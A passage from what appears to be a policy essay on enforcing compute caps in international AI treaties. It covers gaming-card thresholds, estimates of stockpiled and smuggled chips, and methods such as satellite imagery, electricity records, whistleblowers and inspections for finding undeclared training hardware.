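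Each block's training state took about 0.2 gigabytes, so all three blocks of the main model would have fit together on any gaming card. The experiments therefore show that the blocks can learn separately, but not that the method can train a model too big for one card. Toth and Oprisa also simulated unreliable networks. The loss was as good as in lockstep training when 86% of updates arrived in time, but much worse when fewer than about 60% did. Home computers would therefore have to be fairly dependable even with this method.

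### Where a legal definition can draw the line

American export rules judge each type of chip separately. PC Gamer's *US gov fires a warning shot at Nvidia* explains that a card's speed and speed per unit of chip area decide whether it needs a licence. Nvidia responded with what appeared to be a slowed-down RTX 4090 that fell just below the limit for China. Gina Raimondo, then the commerce secretary, warned that if a company redesigned a chip around the line to enable AI, she would "control it the very next day".

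The rules also exempt many chips that are not "designed or marketed for use in data centers", so Chinese buyers still had partial legal access to gaming cards, according to IAPS. IAPS would keep this distinction for now because chip designers could find ways around any technical definition proposed so far. But the distinction depends on the manufacturer's intent, and owners can use the cards differently. Chinese workshops already rebuild gaming cards with more memory for AI work. Nvidia's driver licence forbids using many consumer cards in data centres, but this is only a contractual restriction.

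Limits on chip speed can also start to cover ordinary processors. Chip designers are building matrix circuits into server CPUs, partly because sending data to a separate AI chip causes delays. According to *A Growing Yard*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, American export controls have begun to cover such processors as a result.

MIRI's draft mostly avoids these problems by adding up the computing power of all the chips in a cluster. Scher and colleagues concede that there is no clear line between AI chips and other chips, so any chips that could train or run AI models count towards the total. An owner with enough cards would exceed the limit even if each card were slowed down. But the rule can also apply to businesses that have nothing to do with AI. An esports venue with 38 RTX 5090s in one building would be over the limit, and so would an animation studio with 48 RTX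 4090s. Both would have to move their cards to a monitored facility unless the treaty exempted them.

The newer memory limit is less clear. The legal text of the amended definition published by MIRI sets it at 1,280 gigabytes of "accelerator memory", but the explanation above that text refers to high-bandwidth memory, the expensive kind attached to data-centre chips. Rahman's paper also counts only high-bandwidth memory, which gaming cards lack. One passage in the paper gives the limit as 4,000 gigabytes, apparently by mistake.

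The wording makes no difference for the two top gaming cards in the table, because a set of either reaches the speed limit before it reaches 1,280 gigabytes. For the slower RTX 4060, the legal text would lower the limit from about 260 cards in one place to 160, which would affect few owners. The wording matters more for professional workstation cards such as Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000, which has 96 gigabytes of ordinary graphics memory and about half the speed of an H100. Under the legal text, 14 of these cards would need registration. If only high-bandwidth memory counted, an owner could have 31 without registering them, with almost 3,000 gigabytes in total. That would bring back much of the gap the amendment was meant to close.

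A broad reading would affect people who pose no risk. Apple has sold desktop computers with up to 512 gigabytes of memory shared between the graphics processor and the rest of the machine. If shared memory counted, three of them in one office would be a covered chip cluster, even though they are far slower than 16 H100s. A better rule might count every kind of memory but apply only to clusters above some minimum speed.

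Manufacturers could also limit the AI performance of gaming cards. IAPS says Nvidia has already done this with some consumer cards, and recommends that chip makers look for ways to make them more distinct from data-centre chips. An earlier limit on cryptocurrency mining is a discouraging precedent. In 2021 Nvidia began selling gaming cards that mined Ethereum at about half speed, but by mid-2022 miners had most of them running at full speed.

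### The cost of a lower threshold

Scher and colleagues expect that the limit of 16 H100-equivalents might have to fall, perhaps to 8. At that level, 19 RTX 5090s or 24 RTX 4090s in one place would need registration, which would still affect few private owners. With a limit of one H100-equivalent, a hobbyist with three of these cards in one computer would have to register. A limit below 0.42 would cover every owner of an RTX 5090.

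How soon a treaty would face that choice depends on algorithms. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, the threshold has to fall just as fast to keep out equally capable models:

> log(16 ÷ 0.42) ÷ log(3) ≈ 3.3 years

After that, a single RTX 5090 would be over the limit. Rahman assumes that algorithms would improve by only 50% a year under MIRI's agreement, in which case this would take about nine years. Faster gaming cards would shorten both periods. The ban on algorithmic research therefore does more than any other part of MIRI's plan to keep ordinary people's computers out of the register, although it affects those people least directly.

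Governments could also try to slow home internet connections to prevent pooling. Rahman rates the burden on the public as extreme and does not recommend this measure, partly because low-communication training would still work at lower speeds.

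## Stockpiled and smuggled chips

Hidden data-centre chips are far more dangerous than hidden gaming cards because they have the memory and fast links that training needs. A treaty could make factories report every new chip, but buyers would already own tens of millions of chips when it took effect. Inspectors can only monitor the use of chips they know about, so a compute cap depends on an accurate count of existing chips.

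Scher and colleagues don't expect owners to report their chips voluntarily. Some would refuse, and the United States and China would each assume that the other was hiding chips. A software update that could make existing chips report their location wouldn't replace the search, because owners could decline to install it.

### The world's stock of chips

Epoch AI counted 15.7 million H100-equivalents in late 2025. In an Epoch AI essay, *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, Josh You (2026) put the total at around 20 million in May. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025, so most of this hardware is new. If sales in 2026 only matched those of 2025, the total would now be around 30 million.

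The table gives approximate ownership at the end of 2025, based on Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) and a total of 20 million.

| Owner | Share | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 25% | 5 million |
| Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together | 46% | 9 million |
| Chinese companies | just over 5% | 1 million |
| Everyone else | 24% | 5 million |

Most of the stock is easy to count because five American companies own 71% of it, up from 63% in early 2024, and know where their chips are. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their chips from such companies, so they would add little to the count.

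The remaining quarter is harder to account for, and public data isn't enough to do it. Epoch AI tracks who owns chips, not which country they are in, and American companies often build data centres abroad. Its headline figures leave out smuggled chips and manufacturers' unsold stock. They also count a chip once its maker delivers it, often to a company that only assembles servers. Even for Google's own chips, the estimate ranges from 3.1 to 4.5 million H100-equivalents. That range is about 7% of the world's stock, so nobody could tell from these figures if 1% were missing.

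### What a missing 1% could do

One per cent of Epoch AI's 15.7 million is 157,000 H100-equivalents. Suppose the owner keeps them all in one place and trains in 16-bit arithmetic, where an H100 performs 990 TFLOP/s, at 40% of full speed:

> 157,000 × 990 TFLOP/s × 40% ≈ 6.2×10^19 FLOP/s
>
> 10^24 FLOP ÷ 6.2×10^19 FLOP/s ≈ 4.5 hours
>
> 10^26 FLOP ÷ 6.2×10^19 FLOP/s ≈ 19 days

With a stock of 20 million, 1% would take about 3.5 hours and 15 days.

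About 80 H100s can perform 10^24 FLOP in a year, and 80 is one chip in every 200,000. No government could count chips that precisely, so MIRI's cap also depends on finding the places where people use hidden chips. A cap of 10^26 FLOP would allow a less precise count, because breaking it within a year takes about 8,000 H100s, or one chip in 2,000.

A single site with 157,000 H100s would draw about 110 megawatts before cooling, and intelligence services could almost certainly find it. The owner could split the chips across 100 sites of 1,570 each, but training would be slower. If Epoch AI's trend for the compute wasted by extra replicas holds, the split would require about 2.4 times as much compute, so the run to 10^26 FLOP would take about six weeks. This assumes the links between sites are fast enough to keep the chips busy. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether anyone would notice a site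 of about this size.

Spreading the chips over 9,800 sites of 16 chips each would slow the run much more. In Rahman's simulation, 4,706 such sites with home-speed connections needed 740 days to reach 10^26 FLOP. Twice as many would need about a year at best and would produce a worse model than a single cluster with the same compute. Scattering the chips therefore lengthens the run from weeks to months or a year, which gives investigators more time and thousands more places to look.

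### Chips smuggled to China

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but smugglers have brought them in anyway. This smuggling is the best evidence of how many chips can go missing from official records. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had reached China this way by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's AI computing power.

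In the first of two separate calculations, Epoch AI added up the chips that reportedly left legitimate supply chains. Indictments and news investigations from 2024 and 2025 describe about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI lowered this figure to allow for false reports and for chips that may never have reached China. It then assumed that about a quarter of the trade had come to light and scaled the figure up to 530,000. That share is mostly a guess, informed by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and it is the largest source of uncertainty in the estimate.

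The other calculation covers the market inside China. Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers in 2024, between 38 and 150, by the number of chips each might handle in a year, from about 200 to 12,000. It assumed that some buyers import chips without using a seller and raised the total to account for them. This gave an estimate of 700,000 chips, and Epoch AI combined the two results.

Other estimates are similar. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated 140,000 smuggled chips for 2024 alone, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. The newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. But these estimates share much of their evidence. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI took much of its market calculation from CNAS. CNAS (2025) also found 132 online listings for restricted chips, which implied a stock of about 100,000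 H100s, but called this data patchy and probably unreliable.

Two cases make up almost 90% of the reported chips, and neither had been proven in court when Epoch AI published its estimate. The larger case involves Supermicro, an American server maker. In March 2026, prosecutors announced the arrest of one of its co-founders, whom they accuse of masterminding a $2.5 billion smuggling scheme (Fortune, 2026). They allege that a front company ordered far more servers than it could house and passed most of them to brokers, who sent them to China. The indictment specifically describes only $510 million worth of servers reaching China.

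In the other case, Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 when it catalogued the company's equipment. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, reported in September that Megaspeed's ultimate owners may have ties to China. A treaty's inspectors would likewise compare purchases with the chips on site. They could learn this way that about 50,000 chips were missing, but not where they went.

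C4ADS also found smaller flows in public records. Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. Trade data showed 50 shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million. These totals are far smaller than those in the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases, but they cover only chips that the records explicitly mention.

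Smuggling even a few hundred chips can matter a lot if the cap is low. In a Florida case, prosecutors told the court that smugglers used a fake property company in Tampa to send 400 Nvidia A100s to China through Thailand and Malaysia. The A100 is an older chip, about a third as fast as an H100, but 400 of them running in one place at 40% of full speed would exceed MIRI's cap in under eight months.

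American policy loosened in January 2026, when the government began allowing case-by-case sales of chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200. In *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), the Institute for Progress (IFP), another Washington think tank, estimated that the rule could permit exports of up to a million chips. That is more than Epoch AI's central estimate of the total smuggled through 2025. If licensed sales replaced smuggling, though, they would make a later count easier because they leave records.

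The smuggled chips are missing from American records but may be known in China, where reselling them is legal. The Chinese government could probably find many of them if it wanted an honest count, but if it wanted to cheat, it could use chips that Nvidia's records place in Singapore or Malaysia. The American government could cheat too, and it has access to far more chips. Scher and colleagues think that even secret government programmes probably bought their chips through traceable channels at some point.

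### Stockpiling before a treaty

Buyers can also stockpile legally if they know restrictions are coming. The American plan to restrict exports of high-bandwidth memory leaked almost six months before the rules took effect in December 2024. According to IFP, the Chinese company Huawei used the time to buy a year's supply. Huawei had also obtained more than two million advanced chip dies, the bare pieces of silicon that go into finished chips, by ordering them from TSMC through shell companies. A count of finished chips would miss both stockpiles.

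A treaty would probably come with much longer warning, because governments would discuss a cap for months or years. Any that expected to sign could set chips aside before inspectors arrived. Partly for this reason, Scher and colleagues suggest that states begin tracking clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents before the treaty takes effect.

### How long hidden chips stay useful

Chips wear out slowly enough that a large hidden stockpile could stay useful for years. Meta's failure rate while training Llama 3.1 was equivalent to about 17% of its chips failing each year. At that rate, if every failure destroyed a chip, half of a hidden stockpile would be gone in under four years and about 85% in ten. But the remaining 15% of a 157,000-chip stockpile could still perform 10^26 FLOP in four months.

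The real losses would probably be lower, because technicians can fix many failures by restarting or repairing a machine, and stored chips wear much less than chips that run hot all day. But a hidden programme could not openly buy replacements or spare parts.

Companies often retire working chips because newer ones do the same job more cheaply. A treaty that slowed chip development would remove much of this incentive. At the current rate of improvement, a new chip is almost five times as efficient as one from five years earlier. Rahman assumes that efficiency would improve by 6% a year under MIRI's agreement, which would make a five-year-old chip only about a quarter less efficient than a new one. Hidden chips would therefore remain nearly as good as the ones inspectors were monitoring.

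Better algorithms could more than make up for the dying chips. Even at the slower 50% a year that Rahman assumes for algorithms under the agreement, a stockpile that lost 17% of its chips each year would become more capable, if its owner had access to the improvements:

> 0.83 × 1.5 ≈ 1.25

The models that could be trained on the stockpile would improve as if it had grown by a quarter each year. Waiting for old chips to fail would not be enough unless a treaty also slowed algorithmic research much more than Rahman assumes.

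### How MIRI's agreement would make the count

Scher and colleagues propose requiring all owners of covered chip clusters to declare them, and checking the declarations against several years of sales records from chip and server makers. Governments could also buy chips or offer cheap electricity to owners who move their chips into monitored buildings. Large data centres could stay where they are once they had cameras, seals and inspectors. Owners of clusters below about 1,000 H100-equivalents would have to move their chips into a monitored facility, but would still own them and could use them remotely.

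The draft also has rules to stop chips from leaving the register later. Owners would need to give 14 days' notice and get approval from the treaty's technical body before moving chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction, because an owner could otherwise report chips as dead and repair them in secret. For the same reason, the draft forbids salvaging parts without permission.

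The treaty text sets a deadline of 120 days for the count, but an appendix expects counting the smallest clusters to take up to two years. The table compares the appendix's schedule with the time a cluster of each size would need to reach the cap, assuming 8-bit arithmetic and 50% of full speed.

| Clusters larger than | Registered by | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | day 1 | 1.2 days |
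| 1,000 H100s | day 10 | 12 days |
| 100 H100s | day 100 | 117 days |
| 16 H100s | year 2 | 2 years |

The registration deadlines roughly match the time needed to reach the cap, but only for the smallest cluster in each group. A cluster of 9,000 H100s could reach the cap in about 31 hours but go unregistered until day 10, and one of 90 could reach it in about 130 days but go unregistered into the second year. Owners who used this gap would gain little at first, since dozens of models have already passed 10^24 FLOP. The greater danger is that owners could use the delay to hide chips for later. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this drawback of counting in stages.

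Most chips would still be on the register within days, because a few very large data centres hold most of them. Scher and colleagues rate sales records as very useful to domestic authorities for clusters of 1,000 H100-equivalents or more, but only somewhat useful for clusters of 100 or fewer. For these smaller clusters, they would rely more on payments to owners, undercover operations and monitoring of the black market, including repair shops. They think smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, a range broadly similar to Epoch AI's.

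These measures work best when a government wants to find the chips. They work much less well if the government itself is hiding them, and other countries would then have to rely on their own intelligence services and surprise inspections.

### Plan A's hidden programme

*AI 2040*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project recommends rather than predicts, considers the case of a government that cheats. In Plan A, the United States and China trace existing chips through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC, then move them to data centres that both sides can audit. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports an estimate that this process would find 98.5% of the chips. Each side has to assume that the other has hidden the remaining 1.5% and is using it to train the most dangerous military AI it can.

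The scenario estimates that if China began diverting chips a year before the deal and did so competently, it could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. In the branch where China tries this, it builds a secret programme under a hydroelectric dam with about 500,000 H100-equivalents, out of about 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029.

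Based on the smuggling estimates, 1.5% looks optimistic for a count made today, since the chips smuggled by the end of 2025 were probably about 3% of the world's stock. Those chips would be only 0.3% of the 200 million in the scenario, but their number would be the same, apart from those that had failed. Plan A and MIRI's agreement treat that fact very differently.

A programme with 500,000 H100-equivalents could perform 10^26 FLOP in under six days, so Plan A relies on legal developers staying far ahead rather than on preventing such runs. Legal AI research would use about half of the world's chips, 200 times as many as the hidden programme had. Plan A therefore expects the programme to need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, in the hope that better verification will expose it by then. To protect the legal developers' lead, Plan A restricts algorithms more than chips, since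 a hidden programme could copy a leaked algorithm but not a data centre.

Under MIRI's agreement, whoever held the same 500,000 chips would be the most powerful AI developer in the world, because everyone else would have to stop at 10^24 FLOP. MIRI's plan therefore needs a much more complete count of chips than Plan A. Plan A can tolerate more uncounted chips, but it leaves a larger total stock, which Tom Davidson called "dry tinder".

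The writers give a covert programme less than a 10% chance of both staying hidden and progressing fast enough to win, and they conclude that it would not be worth trying. They disagreed among themselves about covert programmes and consider their estimates very uncertain. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that slowing America might be a goal in itself, so China could sign the deal, run a secret programme, and gain from the American slowdown even if the programme failed. The 10% figure doesn't answer this objection, because it only covers whether a programme would succeed. Whether a government would start one also depends on what it would lose if caught.

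## Finding hardware that was never declared

Any compute cap needs a way to find undeclared chips. Sixteen H100s, the most that MIRI's draft would leave unregistered, draw roughly 16 kilowatts, about as much as two electric cars charging at home. The smallest data centres that researchers have reliably identified in satellite images draw about 10 megawatts, some 600 times more. Investigators would need purchase records or someone who knows where the chips are to find anything much smaller.

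In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), of the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory, examine how far each search method reaches. They expect governments to cope better with new chips, which they can track from the factory, and with declared chips, which inspectors can monitor one by one, than with existing chips that were never declared. When a violation takes fewer chips, tracking and monitoring get only slightly harder, but searching gets much harder because a small cluster is difficult to distinguish from its surroundings.

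### Satellite and thermal images

Data centres differ from other buildings mainly in their cooling equipment, but the equipment in smaller ones is more ordinary. The first three rows below use Koopmanschap and Barten's figures, and the last extends them to a single unregistered node.

| H100s | Power | Cooling equipment | Who else uses that much power day and night |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Rows of cooling towers or large chiller plants | 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide, cryptocurrency mines, smelters, paper mills |
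| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on hospitals and hotels | Up to 30,000 data centres, large hospitals, cold stores |
| 100 | 100 kW | Packaged air conditioners, as on 43% of American commercial buildings | Millions of American commercial customers |
| 16 | 16 kW | Air conditioning of household size | More still |

Ten thousand H100s fit into a building of about 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of American commercial buildings smaller than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of towers beside one that small looks unusual. A cluster of 100 H100s fits into a 12-metre shipping container that looks ordinary from the outside.

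In 2025, the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer tested a program that classifies satellite images. It recognized every data centre above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four smaller ones, which drew 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. Four misses are weak evidence, and Koopmanschap and Barten point out that this single study shows what outsiders can do at 10 megawatts but doesn't prove that smaller sites are undetectable, and intelligence agencies may do better. Aircraft and drones could take sharper pictures, but these would still show only the outside of the building, and the flights would need permission.

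Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, consider infrared images especially promising because the heat from chips is hard to mask. Infrared images have the same problem of scale, though, because chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat. A 16-chip node gives off only about as much heat as the boiler in a family home.

A detection limit of 10 megawatts would be good enough for some plans. ControlAI and Aguirre both set their outright bans at 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times MIRI's cap. Ten thousand H100s at half speed in 8-bit arithmetic would take more than three years to complete a run of that size, so satellites could find most single sites that could finish one faster. However, the same chips would reach MIRI's cap in 28 hours.

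Splitting a run across many sites also affects satellite detection less than one might expect. Rahman's 34-node design for 10^25 FLOP uses 544 chips, which would draw about half a megawatt in one building. That is the size of the two smallest sites that Clymer's program missed, so satellites would probably miss this run whether or not the developer split it. Splitting matters at 10^26 FLOP, where Rahman's design uses 75,000 chips. In one place, they would draw about 75 megawatts, and satellites would almost certainly find them.

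All of this assumes that nobody is hiding the building. If a government is, Koopmanschap and Barten don't think outsiders could rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that an undersea site of 100,000 H100-equivalents would be feasible only under demanding conditions. Satellites could probably track its construction well, but the finished site would be much harder to find. The paper describes underwater microphones as more promising than thermal images for finding it.

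### Electricity records

A data centre uses a lot of power at a nearly constant rate, while most businesses use much less at night. Utilities could search their records for that pattern. A 10-megawatt load is easy to spot but hard to identify, because smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines have similar ones. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the United States, some of which draw hundreds of megawatts. A 100-kilowatt cluster would look like an ordinary commercial customer with refrigerators or telecoms equipment, and a 16-chip node uses a sixth of that power.

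Electricity records are most useful alongside images. A hidden data centre that looks like a warehouse from above may still use far more power than a warehouse should, so each method can catch sites that the other would miss. But utilities have to cooperate, and their records don't include sites that generate their own power.

Sensors that pick up vibration, noise or electromagnetic emissions could help detect underground sites. They have to be close to the suspected site, so Koopmanschap and Barten regard them as a way to confirm a suspicion rather than to search.

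### Purchases and payments

Records can show that chips exist even when nobody has located them. Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that Epoch AI has traced about 78% of the world's AI chips to the companies that own them, but has located the buildings for only 15%. Its search for buildings focused on the largest sites. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that the many data centres below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount of computing power.

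Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the remaining 4.5 million chips too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. That number is a rough upper limit on the size of any hidden cluster. The limit doesn't help much with small clusters, since a million chips would fill more than 60,000 nodes of 16 chips each.

Wasil and colleagues propose that governments look for suspicious purchases in customs and banking data. One warning sign would be a region that imports far more AI chips than its declared data centres need. Banks could report unusual purchases of AI hardware, as they already report possible money laundering. In the early 2010s, one report of possible laundering led American investigators to an international bribery scheme, and they seized more than $100 million. *AML for AI as a verification mechanism*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also proposes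 adapting anti-money-laundering checks to find undeclared data centres and training runs.

Rahman thinks the same approach would work against distributed training. Banks already look for customers who split a large payment to stay below a reporting limit, and auditors could look for buyers who split a large order of chips. Such audits would probably miss the two nodes that could break MIRI's cap, because many universities and companies spend as much on servers, and a buyer who already owned the chips would not need to buy any.

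### Six layers of verification

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, put little weight on any of the methods described so far. They count satellite images, open-source research, financial audits and inspections of suspected sites as supplements, because a determined government could get around each of them. Their design for verifying an AI treaty has six main layers:

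1. security features built into AI chips
2. devices that intercept the data passing between chips
3. sensors that measure power use and similar signals at the chips
4. whistleblower programmes
5. interviews with staff
6. national intelligence agencies

Each layer, once fully built, is meant to be able to verify compliance on its own, so a cheater would have to defeat all six. Baker and colleagues think states could eventually build them all, but the three technical layers still need a lot of research. The three that depend on people could start soon.

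The design covers four tasks, one of which is ensuring that nobody has hidden clusters. A cheating government would exploit whichever task the inspectors do worst, so Baker and colleagues judge a system by its weakest part. Devices attached to declared chips can't reveal undeclared ones, so the search for old chips without built-in security features depends mostly on the layers that involve people and on records of who bought and sold the chips.

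Baker and colleagues' plan covers projects that use thousands of chips for months, and it relies on the large number of people such projects need. OpenAI credited 287 people with contributing to GPT-4, Meta credited 529 for Llama 3, and Google credited 1,254 for Gemini. Baker and colleagues think the layers of the plan that involve people could work even if a violator trained on thousands of consumer devices, since so many accomplices would have to stay quiet. They don't expect these layers to be reliable for small-scale uses of powerful models, which take only a few people, and the same problem applies to a run on two nodes. They also warn that AI may reduce the number of engineers a large project needs.

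### Whistleblowers

Rahman rated how well several measures would work against distributed training if governments managed to introduce them.

| Measure | Against private groups | Against states | Burden on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low |
| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |
| Capping home bandwidth | High | Low | Extreme |

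Whistleblowing gets a high rating against private groups because a scattered run needs more people than a single data centre. Someone has to buy, install and repair the hardware at every site, and any of them could report it. A simple calculation shows how quickly the risk grows. Suppose each site has a 1% chance per year of producing a report, independently of the others, and the run lasts two years:

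> chance of at least one report = 1 − 0.99^(2 × number of sites)

| Sites | Chance of at least one report |
|---|---|
| 2 | 4% |
| 34 | 50% |
| 170 | 97% |

The 1% is illustrative, since nobody has measured the real figure, and one trusted technician might look after several sites. But the pattern supports Rahman's recommendation of a memory limit, which would force some developers to use about five times as many nodes. It also suggests that his high rating doesn't apply to the two-node run that would break MIRI's cap.

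The usual model for a reward scheme is the whistleblower programme of the US Securities and Exchange Commission. It pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their reports and, according to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Wasil and colleagues describe a case in which three insiders revealed that the bank Merrill Lynch had misused up to $58 billion of customers' money a day. The bank paid $415 million to settle, and the whistleblowers received $83 million.

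Congress is considering a similar scheme for chip smuggling. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would pay people who tell the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security about illegal exports, and protect them from retaliation. According to IANS's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, the bureau would have 120 days to set up a secure website for reports, and fines would fund the programme. A House committee approved its version in April 2026. The Senate passed the bill by unanimous consent on 20 May, but it is not yet law. WTFVote's tracking page, *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2025), lists the latest action as "Held at the desk".

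The bill covers illegal exports, and Rahman would add a parallel programme for unauthorized training runs. The difference matters because people who sell or ship chips, or install servers, may not know what the buyer does with them. Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees check what their employer has told inspectors, so that someone who maintains 200 chips at an undeclared site would notice that something was wrong.

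Governments are harder to catch this way, which is why Rahman's rating is low. A reward scheme run by one country can't easily reach people who work on another country's secret project, and the country running the project may watch its staff closely. Baker and colleagues propose that a treaty require companies to send relevant employees on regular visits to a building that foreign inspectors control. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so the employer couldn't tell who had talked. They admit that a government could still defeat the system by choosing loyal people and telling each of them very little.

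Other proposals try to change what insiders think they owe their government. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* recommends that leaders publicly call secret AI development a serious offence even when a superior orders it, and that countries offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Scher and colleagues expect states to sign a treaty like theirs only when many people already fear superintelligence, so some people working on a secret project would probably share that fear.

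### Intelligence agencies

Intelligence agencies can search for undeclared hardware without the other side's cooperation, and they have long experience with secret weapons programmes. In nuclear arms control, they use satellites to look for hidden facilities and radar to detect missile tests. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) notes that the first agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union relied entirely on such remote methods. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, has often learned of violations from national agencies rather than through its own work. Baker and colleagues expect smaller countries in an AI treaty to depend on the United States and China to watch each other.

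AI leaves fewer traces than nuclear weapons do, with no equivalent of a missile test that radar can detect. Koopmanschap and Barten expect little from intercepted communications when all the chips are in one building, because a data centre that trains a model sends most of its data over internal cables. Agents and informants are more promising. Scher and colleagues list AI researchers, data-centre operators, hardware vendors and cooling technicians among the people investigators could interview. They also propose sting operations, in which investigators pose as buyers or sellers of illegal chips, though they don't expect these to work against governments.

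None of these sources gives a size for the smallest cluster that human intelligence can detect, because detection depends on how many people know about the cluster and how well they keep the secret. A technician's tip can reveal 16 chips as easily as 16,000, but a small site has fewer people who could provide a tip.

### Inspections at short notice

A challenge inspection is a visit that one party to a treaty demands at short notice because it suspects a violation. Inspectors can identify a cluster of any size if they enter the room that houses it. Rahman rates the effectiveness of these inspections as medium against both private groups and states, and thinks they suit distributed training because one discovered node may contain evidence of the others. Methods such as Decoupled DiLoCo can keep a run going after it loses a node, so he recommends that inspectors visit all the suspected sites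 at the same time.

New START, a nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, allowed up to 18 inspections a year, but inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic. Rahman cites the treaty as a precedent and writes that the two countries inspected each other's sites 18 times a year from 2011 to 2022. His source, Wasil and colleagues, says only that the treaty provided for 18 inspections a year.

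New START is also an imperfect precedent for finding hidden chips. Its inspectors mostly counted warheads and checked weapons that the other side had already declared, so it is a better model for visits to registered data centres. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a closer precedent because it lets a member state request an inspection on suspicion alone.

The bigger difficulty is to know where to go. Suppose investigators screen the electricity records of a million businesses for the 34 nodes in Rahman's 10^25 FLOP design. Suppose also that the screening is far better than anything researchers have demonstrated at this scale, and flags 90% of the nodes and only 1% of the other businesses:

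> nodes flagged: 34 × 90% ≈ 31
>
> innocent businesses flagged: 1,000,000 × 1% ≈ 10,000

Inspectors would have to visit about 330 buildings for each node they found. At 18 visits a year, finding one node would take about 18 years. Domestic police could search more buildings than foreign inspectors could, but they would also need a tip or a purchase record to narrow the list.

### Internet traffic

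Nodes in a run split between sites have to exchange updates over the public internet, which makes the run more exposed to monitoring than a single hidden data centre. Rahman still rates the effectiveness of traffic monitoring as very low against everyone. Most internet traffic is encrypted, so monitors could see only how much data moves and between which addresses. In his designs for 10^25 FLOP runs, each node needs less than 40 megabits per second, which is below the average upload speed of an American home connection.

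The Covenant-72B run suggests that real nodes might need to download considerably more than Rahman assumes. Heavier and steadier traffic might be easier to notice, but his scenario allows only 100 megabits per second, and the average American household can download three times as fast. He says more research is needed on whether any form of traffic analysis could work, though he expects the evaders to keep the advantage.

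Rahman's table gives bandwidth caps a high rating against private groups, but he rejects them in the text as infeasible. The rating assumes that a government could limit every connection. In practice, authorities would have too many broadband customers to check, and a fast connection costs almost nothing compared with the chips in a node.

### What researchers would need to measure

Nobody seems to have published a detection rate for small, scattered clusters. Rahman's ratings are his own judgements, and Koopmanschap and Barten's size limits come mainly from one test of satellite images and reasoning about which buildings look alike. The evidence is better for sites that inspectors already know about. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports that the strongest attempt to hide training from a power-based detector went undetected in about one in seven runs after a day, and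 needed 93% more compute to reach the same result.

A blind trial could measure how well inspectors can find hidden sites. Volunteers could train small, legal models on 16-chip nodes at several dozen ordinary locations. An independent team would get only the records that a treaty might provide, such as electricity use, chip sales and satellite images, and would try to find the nodes among thousands of other buildings. The organizers could report what share of the nodes the team found, how many innocent sites it flagged and how long the search took. Repeating the trial with clusters of 100 and 1,000 chips would show how large a cluster must be before each method starts to work.

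Wasil and colleagues propose an exercise that needs no hardware, in which one group plans a secret training run, another works out how to catch it, and the first then revises its plan. Baker and colleagues also want outside experts to attack verification systems before governments depend on them, starting with pilot projects. Their list of priority research problems covers only the three technical layers, partly because their work is unclassified. That leaves no equivalent research agenda for the layers that involve people, on which the search for hidden chips would most depend. A first step could be to study how long past secret projects of different sizes stayed secret, which would replace the invented 1% above with an estimate based on evidence.

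Koopmanschap and Barten suggest looking for new or combined methods that could find smaller clusters, or else establishing the size below which no method works. They caution that detection may be harder to improve than monitoring of known chips. Establishing that limit would still help treaty writers, who would then know how low they could set a cap before its enforcement depended entirely on chip records and informants.

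## Checking that declared chips are not training

Even a complete register of chips would not enforce a compute cap by itself. A company could run a banned training job in a data centre that inspectors know about and tell them the chips are only serving customers. MIRI's draft agreement would make owners switch off any chips whose work inspectors can't identify, so without good checks it would shut down many useful services.

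The simplest check limits how much data can pass between groups of chips. It would greatly slow large pretraining runs but may do little to slow reinforcement learning. More thorough checks record the traffic and re-run samples of the work, measure the chips' electric current, or use cryptographic proofs. All of these have prototypes, but nobody has shown that any of them works in a large commercial data centre.

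### How interconnect limits work

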